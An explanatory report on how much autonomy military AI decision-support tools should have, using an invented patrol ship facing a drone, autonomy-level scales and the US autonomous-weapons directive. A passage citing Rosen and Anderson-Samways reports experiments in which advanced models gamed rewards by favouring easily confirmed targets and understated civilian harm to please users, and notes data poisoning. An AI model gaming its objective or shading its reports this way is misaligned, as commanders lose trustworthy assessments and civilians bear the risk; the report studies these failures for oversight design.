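# How much autonomy to give military AI that proposes responses to perceived aggression

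## What AI decision support does and what "human in the loop" means

A military decision support system is software that collects and analyses information, or proposes options, for a person who then decides. Armed forces have used such software for decades. The older kind follows rules written by programmers. For example, a planner enters an aircraft's fuel and speed, and a formula calculates its range; the same inputs always give the same result. The newer kind uses artificial intelligence, here meaning programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes militaries developing this newer kind for jobs ranging from moving supplies to suggesting which weapon to use on which target.

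This software need not be connected to a weapon. It changes how the commander understands the situation and often which responses the commander considers.

### From sensor to action

When a ship's radar picks up something flying towards it, roughly eight steps come before any response, although crews overlap and repeat these steps and armed forces divide them differently.

1. Detect. Radars, cameras and radio receivers pick up far more than a crew could ever look at, most of it waves, birds and weather. Software filters out the clutter and marks what remains.
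2. Track. Software joins successive echoes into one path and projects the path forward.
3. Identify. Is it an airliner, a gull, a friendly drone, somebody else's drone? Software compares its shape, sound, radio emissions or movement with stored examples.
4. Judge intent. A drone might be filming, lost, testing the crew's reactions or attacking. Some systems now try to predict what an adversary means to do.
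5. Draft options. Staff officers, and increasingly software, set out courses of action, each one a complete option for what the force could do. Software can match weapons to targets, estimate civilian damage and compare an option with the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may use force.
6. Choose. A commander picks an option, asks for a better one, or waits. With decision support, this step belongs to a person.
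7. Act. The ship sends a warning, jams a signal or fires. Automation is old here. Homing missiles have steered themselves for decades.
8. Assess. Did it work? Software compares sensor data from before and after, and the answer feeds the next round.

Officers often summarize this process as the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model from US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Software can help in every phase, and militaries mostly want that help so they can complete the loop faster than the other side.

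Projecting a flight path, the third step, is a physics problem with good equations and plenty of data, but the fourth step, working out why someone sent the drone, depends on understanding people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its review of military decision support that we lack both accurate models and direct observations for predicting human interaction. Combat data is scarce, the enemy works hard to corrupt it, and no amount of computing will remove all the uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do. A system can therefore be excellent at the first three steps and close to guessing at the fourth, while displaying both results in the same way on the same screen.

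Most of the work also happens in the early steps. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel carry out 85 to 90 percent of targeting. By the time a commander chooses a response, other people and programs have already determined what the object is, what it is probably doing and which responses to present.

### Alarms, classifiers and planning tools

"AI" covers software that works, and fails, in very different ways.

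A rule-based alarm is the simplest form of decision support. An engineer writes a rule, for example that a buzzer sounds whenever an object comes within 20 km at more than 40 metres a second without transmitting a friendly code (invented figures). Anyone can read the rule and see why the buzzer went off. The rule fails in situations the engineer did not think of.

Developers train an image classifier on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting the program until its labels mostly match the ones they supplied. For a new picture it returns scores over a fixed list, perhaps 0.8 for "drone", 0.15 for "bird" and 0.05 for everything else. The reason for those scores is hard to determine. But anyone with another set of labelled pictures can count the classifier's errors, which is very useful if those pictures resemble the ones it will process in the field. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail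 in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

A language-model planning tool is a decision support system in which a large language model drafts, compares or ranks plans. A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An officer supplies the track, the intelligence summaries and the commander's orders, and the tool returns a written account of what is probably happening, three things the ship could do, and which of them is best and why. The output isn't limited to a fixed list, and a second run on the same inputs may produce a different ranking. Errors are also much harder to count, because a question like "what should this ship do about this drone?" has no clear correct answer to check against.

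The systems also differ in the reasons they give. The alarm gives none, the classifier gives a score, and the language model gives a fluent explanation, which is persuasive whether or not it reflects how the model reached its recommendation. CSET's list of dangers includes confident falsehoods, fabricated justifications and users who become more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort decision support by function into description, prediction and prescription, and note that many systems do more than one. A language model can do all three in one paragraph without distinguishing description from guesswork.

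A ship could well run all of these programs in sequence, with each one's output feeding the next. Suppose the classifier's 0.8 reaches the language model as the words "hostile drone". The uncertainty is lost, and "hostile" has no basis because the classifier scored only shapes. This can happen without any component malfunctioning.

Language models are already used for this kind of work. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the applications of models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. In June 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

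### In, on and out of the loop

A Pentagon official assured Bloomberg for the same story that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". What does that commit the Pentagon to?

The phrase comes from arguments about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave the definitions that most people still use. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon does both by itself under the eye of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both with no human input at all. The same publication described real systems that fit, more or less:

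- In the loop: Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. Its radar identifies an incoming rocket, and a split second later an operator receives a recommended response. The interceptor flies only if the operator gives the command.
- On the loop: C-RAM, an American gun that protects land bases from rockets and mortar shells. Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, described the operator's role as a veto, with half a second in which to use it. (A US Army publication had the operator certifying the target, which sounds more like a command. Accounts of these systems often disagree on exactly this point.)
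- Out of the loop: Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980. The Navy describes it as able to search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill autonomously. Once a crew sets it to do all that, it needs no further command.

Phalanx is an imperfect example. Human Rights Watch classed it as automatic rather than fully autonomous because it runs a pre-programmed response to a narrow kind of threat, and when a sailor watches the console and can stop it, a human is back on the loop. These terms describe how people use a machine, so switching its mode can change which term applies. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun, which went on trial along the border with North Korea in 2010, needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

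Iron Dome and C-RAM leave their operators about equally little time to think. If the operator freezes, Iron Dome launches nothing, while C-RAM's gun fires if the operator has only a veto. When setting limits on a machine, that default may matter more than the name of the arrangement. Human Rights Watch also distrusted the names, and treats an on-the-loop weapon as out of the loop in effect if the supervision is limited enough. It didn't apply that judgment to C-RAM, which it classed, like Phalanx, as automatic and short of full autonomy, though it reported doubts about how well anyone can supervise such a gun.

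Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The category covers "operator-supervised" weapons too, which have a supervisor who can step in and stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

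The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons with a human "on the loop", and unsupervised autonomous weapons with a human "out of the loop". A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked its target, so that person is "in the loop" even if nobody steers the missile after launch. Being in the loop therefore means that a person selected the target, not that they had control throughout or good information.

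A weapon does not need AI to select and engage targets. Phalanx was doing so long before the current wave of machine learning, while a remotely piloted drone may leave every decision about force to its operator, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

### How the argument moved from weapons to proposals

The public debate began with fully autonomous weapons. In November 2012 *Losing Humanity*, a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a pre-emptive ban on these weapons, which some military and robotics experts then expected within 20 to 30 years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched the following April, and a month later Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that 117 states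 agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts. Those talks opened in Geneva in 2014 and were still going in November 2026. That month, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

In one of the original arguments for a ban, Human Rights Watch said that a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's actions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that a robot could not do this. Judging intent is the fourth step of the sequence, and software can now attempt it with no weapon attached.

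Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the long focus on weapons, which come at the end of the targeting process, overshadowed uses of AI that may matter more, such as decision support. They point to systems such as the American Maven and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which reportedly help to find targets. A person using these tools still formally decides, which satisfies most definitions of "in the loop". The worry is that this person will approve whatever the system proposes because its proposals arrive quickly and look authoritative. Researchers call the underlying tendency automation bias, meaning that people accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Human Rights Watch raised the same problem about C-RAM operators in 2012, so it predates these systems.

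There is also a serious case for AI decision support, because better information earlier gives a commander more control. Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge that faster and more efficient decisions could bring humanitarian as well as strategic benefits. A tool that detects a school next to a target, for example, could help a commander avoid harming civilians. The same system can strengthen or weaken human control, depending on whether its user has the time and knowledge to disagree with it.

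The line between proposing and acting may also move. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. The new text describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a human initiates actions. It also describes possible future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, an arrangement that older terminology calls "human on the loop". The Pentagon replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Still, this shift might take very little new software, because the program that drafts an option could also carry it out if its permissions were changed.

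### The patrol ship

An invented case makes the problem concrete. All its figures are invented too.

A patrol ship is sailing near a disputed strait when its radar detects a drone 15 km away, closing at 50 metres a second. Someone is also jamming the ship's satellite navigation. The crew doesn't know who is flying the drone, whether it is armed, or whether the jamming is related.

If the drone holds its course and speed, it will reach the ship in five minutes. It gets 3 km closer each minute the crew spends thinking.

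The ship carries a language-model planning tool, which receives the drone's track, the jamming alert and the ship's orders. It puts three proposals on the captain's screen:

1. Warn the drone's operator by radio and keep tracking.
2. Jam the drone's control link, the radio connection through which its operator steers it.
3. Fire.

So far the tool has changed nothing outside itself. Each of the three responses needs a limit on autonomy, the point beyond which the tool may not go without a person's decision. May it transmit the warning by itself? May it only tune the jammer to the right frequency, or also switch it on? May it aim the gun? What should happen if the captain has not answered after four minutes?

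## Separating recommendation from execution, function by function

No single label can describe how much autonomy each function of the patrol ship's system has. The manual might call the planning tool "human in the loop", which may be true of the gun even though the camera turns by itself and nobody has written down whether the jammer may tune itself.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) review military AI from target nomination to office paperwork in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They conclude that a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another, so people should name the system they mean. Naming the system is still too coarse for setting limits, because one planning tool can do half a dozen jobs. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum that covers separate functions, such as sensing, identifying and engaging. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) separates how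 much authority people give the machine from whether its job is lethal. Software that steers a camera all day without human approval is highly automated but fairly harmless.

### Four stages and ten levels

The usual way to divide such a system into functions comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000). It splits the work into four stages, and a designer can automate each one to a different degree.

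- Acquiring information: radars and cameras collect signals, and someone or something points them.
- Analysing information: signals become a flight path, a type of object and perhaps a guess about its purpose.
- Selecting a decision: a response emerges from the possible ones.
- Acting: the radio transmits, the jammer comes on or the gun fires.

The degree of automation runs along a ten-level scale. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, contains a version of it. In plain words, from low to high:

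1. The software offers no help.
2. It sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own criteria call for that.
10. It acts without any human intervention.

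The scale fits deciding and acting best, and must be adapted somewhat to cover sensing and analysis. It also describes what a system is permitted to do better than how people use it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with a critic of such models that the models may not describe how operators behave in real settings. A level 5 rating for a jammer therefore means that it needs approval, but doesn't indicate how carefully anyone will think before giving it.

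### From "if you approve" to "unless you object"

Most of the argument about military AI comes down to the step from level 5 to level 6.

Suppose the planning tool proposes jamming the drone's control link. At level 5, the captain sees the proposal and the jammer comes on only if they press "approve". At level 6, the captain sees the same proposal with a 60-second countdown, and the jammer comes on when it ends unless they press "cancel". The model and its reasoning are the same at both levels, and so is the result if the captain is watching and decides in time.

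As with Iron Dome and C-RAM, levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the captain doesn't answer, perhaps because of a second alarm, a dead screen or doubt. The jammer stays off at level 5 but comes on at level 6. A level 5 log also records who approved and when, while a level 6 log records only that nobody objected, so it looks the same whether the captain agreed, hesitated or was out of the room.

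A little algebra shows when a veto arrangement makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is right, *M* the harm from failing to take it when it was right, and *F* the harm from taking it when it was wrong. If the captain doesn't answer, the expected harm is *pM* at level 5 and (1 − *p*)*F* at level 6. Level 6 is therefore better only when

*F* / *M* < *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.8, acting unless the captain vetoes is the better default only if a mistaken action is less than four times as bad as a missed one. With *p* at 0.99, the limit rises to 99 times, which is roughly why a veto is defensible for a gun that shoots at rockets already falling on a base. How often the captain fails to answer affects how much the choice of default matters, but not which default is better.

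There are two reasons to move the patrol ship towards level 5. First, the value of *p* depends on why the drone is coming, the part of the analysis where software's output is closest to a guess. Second, *M* here is the harm from missing this proposal at this moment, which is smaller than the harm from never acting, because a crew that waits 30 seconds can still jam afterwards but can't undo jamming.

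The length of the countdown also matters. During a sixty-second countdown, the ship loses 3 km of distance, but the captain has time to ask a question. A half-second countdown, the figure for the C-RAM gun, makes level 6 hard to distinguish from level 7.

The FAA's standard sets a lower limit on automation than either. For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, it advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4. At that level, the captain who accepts a suggestion to jam has to order someone to set up the jammer. This takes time, but it also involves a second person, who may notice a problem. The standard was written for civil aviation, where aircraft are not normally under attack and a delay is usually the safe choice, so it can't determine the right limit for a warship. But it is stricter than most of what militaries mean by "in the loop".

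### The patrol ship, function by function

The levels below are judgments about the invented case, in which the crew has five minutes.

| Function | Stage | Defensible level | Reversibility, harm if wrong, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a camera towards the drone | Acquiring | 7: acts, then informs | The crew can turn it back in seconds. A mistake leaves another direction unwatched for a moment. Asking first wastes time. |
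| Label the object "drone" or "bird" | Analysing | 7, with the score and the runner-up on display | The crew can correct a label. A wrong one does harm only through later steps, so the score has to travel with it. |
| Explain why the drone is coming | Analysing | 2: sets out the competing explanations | Every later step inherits a wrong guess. The crew has minutes to compare explanations. |
| Draft responses | Selecting | 3: a short list that always includes waiting and turning away | A bad draft is easy to discard, but a missing option is hard to notice. |
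| Send the standard radio warning | Acting | 6: sends it unless the captain vetoes within 20 seconds | Nobody can unsend it, but a needless warning does little harm and an early one gains time. |
| Tune the jammer without transmitting | Acting | 7: acts, then informs | Nothing leaves the ship, and the crew can retune. |
| Switch the jammer on | Acting | 5: acts if the captain approves | The crew can switch it off but can't undo its effect on the drone or on other users of the frequency. There is time for a yes or no. |
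| Aim the gun | Acting | 5: acts if the captain approves | The crew can turn it away again, but the other side may see it and take it as a threat. |
| Fire | Acting | 4: suggests, and the crew fires by its own procedure | Nobody can undo it, and it could start a war. Five minutes is enough for people to decide. |

Some of these entries are arguable. The radio warning is at level 6 only because its wording is fixed. If a language model wrote the message, a needless warning could become an accidental threat, so level 5 would be safer. Observers outside the ship may take aiming the gun for the start of an attack, even though the crew sees it as preparation.

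The appropriate entries in the table can change with the time available. If the drone first appears at 2 km, the crew has 40 seconds, and a level 4 procedure for the gun may be too slow. A captain might then want a defensive gun that is already in automatic mode. Someone still has to decide to switch that mode on before knowing which object will come.

### What a person adds

One argument for treating recommendation as different in kind from execution is that a person can refuse a recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two kinds of system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person acts on it.

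A captain who must approve an AI tool's proposals can look for more evidence before acting. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tool wrongly proposes jamming in 10 of every 100 encounters, and the captain catches half of those mistakes by asking the lookout. The ship then jams wrongly five times instead of ten. This gain depends on the lookout having a separate source of information, such as binoculars. A lookout reading the same screen as the captain will probably miss the same mistakes.

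*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a system for the Brazilian armed forces that is meant to make it practical for officers to reject its recommendations. Each recommendation must come with a justification that the officer can trace back to the data, and a human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect.

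Annett argues in *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence* that faster tools do not reduce the accountability of the people in command, because law and ethics attribute the use of force to human authority. A navy can question a captain, retrain them or put them on trial, but it can't do any of this to a planning tool.

How much of the decision was the captain's is a separate question. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the same four stages in a model in which the final action may come entirely from the person's choice, entirely from the automation, or from a mixture. If a captain approves all of 100 proposals, anyone could have predicted every action from the proposals alone.

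### What the tool has already settled

The case against the distinction is that the software shapes much of the decision before the captain makes it. The patrol ship's tool offered three responses: warn, jam or fire. It did not offer turning away, calling the coastguard or asking a nearby ship's crew what they could see. The captain can reject all three and still not think of a fourth. The order of the proposals also matters, because people tend to treat the first as the normal one. So does the pace, if a new set arrives before the captain has finished reading the last.

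Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that these tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it", so it is a mistake to assume that a tool preserves human judgment merely because it doesn't fire. They give the example of a targeting analyst who picks a target from a ranked list and asks the tool for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for a new plan that uses only the aircraft and weapons already in the area. The new plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, so the officers weigh the risk of the target escaping against the added risk to civilians. A person is involved at every step, but the ranking made this target a priority and the updated damage estimate frames the final choice.

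The memo also lists ways such a tool could fail unnoticed. An enemy could corrupt its training data or feed it false sensor readings. A developer could accidentally reward it for targets that are easy to confirm, so that it prioritizes unimportant ones. It could understate civilian harm because its users prefer low estimates. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models. They say the failures could plausibly occur in military use, but do not show that they have.

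They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, have operators review every such target at each stage, keep readable logs of the model's reasoning, and carry out legal reviews. They also ask for more testing, stricter purchasing standards and better training. If, as they argue, operators can't verify recommendations under time pressure, requiring them to review each one carefully will work only if someone also limits how many they receive.

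Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University reach a similar view in a series of essays. The first part of *Losing the Loop* (2026) describes a person turning from decision-maker into supervisor as software takes over filtering and ranking. The second part sorts systems into five grades, from "assistive" to "high autonomy". Software first carries out tasks at the third grade, but Annett and Giordano argue that it already narrows the commander's options at the second, where it only advises. They say early use in intelligence and surveillance has shown this, but they name no deployment and give no data.

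Their remedy includes mandatory human checkpoints when escalation reaches set thresholds, and logs that others can audit. They would also adjust autonomy to the mission, involving humans more when the risk is high and less when time is short. The drone at 2 km presents both high risk and little time, and they don't explain which should take priority.

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), the same two writers go further and call the usual promise, that no machine will use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that a request to approve a particular strike comes far too late in the process. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes "distributed agency", in which people and networked systems in many places shape a decision together, so that no single moment of choice contains the whole decision.

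### Which objections succeed

Software that chooses which options to present, and in what order, influences the commander's decision. This narrows the distinction between recommendation and execution but does not eliminate it. Staff officers have always chosen which options a commander sees, and nobody regards them as having fired the weapon. Software makes the problem worse because it works faster than a staff, and the same tool on 20 ships can leave out the same option on all of them. The sensible response is to set limits on analysis and on the drafting of options, as the table does, and to let the captain get proposals from another source.

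The objection that a veto comes too late is also weaker than it seems, because a late veto still stops a missile. The objection supports adding earlier checkpoints, as Annett and Giordano propose. Distributed agency makes it harder to assign blame after a mistake, but the action still cannot go ahead without approval.

A person was supposed to add evidence, the ability to refuse, and responsibility. A captain with two seconds to decide has no time to gather evidence and hardly any basis for refusing, so it becomes unfair to hold the captain responsible. The same happens with unlimited time if everything the captain knows comes through the tool. Under these conditions, even a conscientious captain would become the "passive approver" that Blanchard and Bruun warn of. Level 5's only remaining advantage over level 6 is then that nothing happens without an answer.

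The distinction between recommendation and execution fails when a system's output takes effect without anyone acting on it. Such an output is not a recommendation, even if the manual calls it one.

### How a planning tool becomes an executor

Whether a language model's text does anything depends on the software around it.

Suppose the patrol ship's tool writes "point camera at bearing 040". If that line is only displayed on a screen, it is a suggestion. An engineer then adds a small program that converts such lines into commands and sends them to the camera. This gives the tool write access, meaning permission to change something in another system, where before it could only read. The model and its test results have not changed, but the camera now moves when the model produces that line. The same few lines of code could connect the tool to the jammer or to the system that sends out orders.

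Developers call a model an "agent" when software lets it carry out steps of this sort towards a goal. *Agentic AI and the Pentagon's Integration Challenge* (Brown, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2026) says that such systems are moving quickly from demonstration to deployment in the Pentagon. As one precaution against the problem, the Brazilian proposal would restrict each agent to a subset of the data and tools. An agent that plans supply routes would then have no access to the jammer, however badly it malfunctioned.

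A tool can also become an executor without receiving any new permission. For example, a language model might mark tracks as "hostile" in a ship's shared track list. Years earlier, a different contractor programmed the ship's jammer to transmit at any track marked "hostile". Once someone connects the jammer to the list, the model's label switches it on, even though each component works as specified and nobody decided to let a language model jam anything.

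This gets harder to spot as the number of programs grows. The *Research and Commentary* page of INSS, the National Defense University's research institute, describes a 2026 theory that treats military AI as an ecology of specialized agents whose relationships determine how good the decisions are. If that is right, reviewing each agent by itself will miss much of what makes the decisions good or bad.

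One approval can also cover several actions. A captain who approves a plan called "track and respond" may have approved a camera movement now and a jamming signal three minutes later, because the software treats the approval as permission for everything in the plan.

The rules may not cover any of this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the US directive on autonomous weapons does not extend to decision support, but Annett and Giordano read it as requiring human involvement more broadly. An essay in War on the Rocks reports that a June 2026 memorandum ordered a rewrite of the directive.

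### What happens if no person does anything?

A reviewer can test by experiment whether each function only recommends or also executes. The reviewer connects the whole system as it will be at sea, but replaces the jammer and the gun with recorders that log commands. The reviewer then feeds in a drone track, lets the tool produce its proposals, and waits until the longest timer has run out, with nobody touching the controls. Any command that reaches the camera, the radio, another ship, or the recorders in place of the jammer and the gun counts as execution.

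Any test of whether a system can act without approval has to include its timers, because the answer often depends on a setting. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes such a setting in a civilian software platform. In "supervised" mode, an agent submits an action for review and, if nobody replies before the timeout, applies the "timeout action" the user selected beforehand. In "controlled" mode, it acts only after explicit approval. A person reviewing a request before the timeout could easily mistake one mode for the other.

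The reviewer should repeat the test after every change to permissions, connections or timers, even if the model is the same. It's also worth repeating the test with the captain's screen switched off, because a captain who needs the screen to veto a response can't do so if it fails.

With the levels in the table, the patrol ship's camera turns, the standard warning goes out after 20 seconds and the jammer tunes itself. After four minutes without an answer, the drone is 3 km away, the jammer is not transmitting, the gun has not moved and the crew has one minute left. If the navy finds that unacceptable, it can call a second officer at two minutes, or it can decide openly that the jammer should come on by itself. The jammer would then start without anyone accepting a recommendation, so it would need the limits that apply to a machine that acts.

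## What the existing rules require and what they leave open

Suppose the patrol ship belongs to the US Navy, and a reviewer has to determine whether the rules permit its settings. Most of the rules concern weapons, and a language model that displays text on a captain's screen is not obviously a weapon. The reviewer therefore has to check whether each rule binds the navy and whether it covers a tool that only recommends responses.

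### Which systems the US directive covers

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09. It applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether their force is lethal or non-lethal, and kinetic (such as a bullet) or non-kinetic (such as a jamming signal). It does not cover unarmed vehicles, mines, cyber capabilities or any system that is not a weapon system.

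That last exclusion matters most for the planning tool. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which covers a weapon and the related equipment it needs to work on its own. The ship's gun can fire without a language model, so the directive probably doesn't cover a separate tool that only displays text.

However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that points out possible targets to an operator, ranks the targets an operator has selected, or times the shot. A decision support system could do any of these jobs. The same ranking program could therefore fall under the directive when it is built into a gun's fire control, but not when it runs on a separate laptop. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who read the directive as not covering decision support, are right about the laptop version, while Annett and Giordano's broader reading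 fits the built-in one.

The reviewer shouldn't decide which of these applies from the contractor's description of the product alone. If the planning tool's commands reach the gun without anyone operating the controls, the reviewer should treat the tool as part of the weapon.

The directive excludes cyber systems. If the crew hacked the drone's control link instead of jamming it, the directive would not cover the hacking software, even though the effect on the drone may be the same. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. The reviewer would have to look up those policies separately.

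### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers of the weapons it covers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the term is flexible and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

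This is a sensible reason to set limits function by function, but the directive gives reviewers no minimum decision time or maximum number of approvals per hour to check. Two reviewers could both quote the directive correctly and still disagree about whether the operator of the same jammer exercises appropriate judgment.

Some of its other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. Developers must test it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The controls must show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

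These make a good checklist for the planning tool even if the directive doesn't cover it. For example, the ship's standard radio warning goes out after 20 seconds unless the captain vetoes it. If the screen displays only "radio warning proposed", the captain can't tell that the warning will go out if they do nothing, so the design fails the test.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds, along with the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't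 targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

The directive exempts four groups from this extra review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle or vessel against time-critical or saturation attacks, meaning attacks that leave very little time or involve too many threats at once. They may target only equipment, not people.
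- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again by targeting only equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and a design that allows appropriate human judgment. It only skips the senior officials.

The patrol ship's gun would probably qualify under the exemption for defending crewed vessels if it has an automatic mode, targets only objects, and has a supervisor who can stop it. A missile 20 seconds from the ship is much easier to classify as a time-critical attack than a drone that is five minutes away and may only be filming, and the directive gives no threshold in seconds.

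The exemption depends on how the navy intends to use the gun, so it doesn't lapse just because a drone turns out to be harmless. But the regional and functional commanders who run US operations must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside its exempt category without specific approval. A captain who leaves the gun in automatic mode all afternoon because someone saw a drone in the morning may be using it outside that category without approval.

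If the jammer counts as a weapon and only affects equipment, the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force means the navy could let it switch itself on without asking the three senior officials. The directive therefore won't impose the level 5 limit proposed earlier, though the navy may be stricter than the directive and adopt it. The exemption depends on the kind of force and the kind of target, so it applies even if the jammed drone could fall on a fishing boat.

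A weapon that has passed the senior review must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. Replacing the language model inside a weapon could qualify, although the directive doesn't define "substantially". The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

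Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group without imposing major new limits on developers. In their view, it turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow.

### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, devoted much of his essay in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (May 2025) to correcting people who think it does. He said the phrase "human in the loop" was left out intentionally. He also said the directive doesn't ban any autonomous weapons or regulate research and prototypes. The Congressional Research Service likewise reports that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

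In Horowitz's view, human judgment means that someone accountable for the use of force makes an informed decision beforehand. A commander authorizes the Phalanx gun to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic when there are too many threats for a person to handle. Both have exercised judgment, even though nobody approves each shot. He also imagines a missile that, once a pilot launches it, finds its own target with computer vision and cannot be recalled. He compares this to existing radar-guided missiles, which also leave the decision with the person who launches them.

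He therefore suggests dropping the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". They imply that someone watches the weapon continuously, which isn't true even of many conventional weapons.

Two years earlier, Human Rights Watch (2023) had rejected the policy itself, calling the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", a stronger demand than appropriate judgment. This criticism may be right, but Horowitz still reads the directive's wording correctly.

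His examples are also easier than the patrol ship case. A sailor can reasonably switch Phalanx to automatic in advance because an incoming missile is fairly easy to recognize and the right response is clear. Nobody on the patrol ship knows why the drone is coming. The captain's decision that morning can't include a judgment about this particular drone, so treating it as the human judgment would leave out the hardest part of the problem.

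Dropping the loop terms would also lose a useful distinction between a machine that needs approval and one that acts unless someone objects. It would be better to keep the distinction and write down what happens when nobody answers.

On the other hand, Horowitz's own standard is quite demanding for decision support. A captain who presses "approve" is in the loop by any definition, but if everything the captain knows about the drone came from the tool, it's doubtful that the decision was informed. A reviewer who asks what information the captain had will find more problems than one who only checks for an approval button.

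### The new orders of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a yearly review of the directive. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum doesn't mention a human in the loop or say how much human judgment the new text should require.

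The deadline was 3 September, but officials were still revising the directive late that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of a Washington Post story. The 2023 text applies until the Pentagon replaces it, so a reviewer should check for a newer version before relying on it. There is some debate about how much should change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need only an update.

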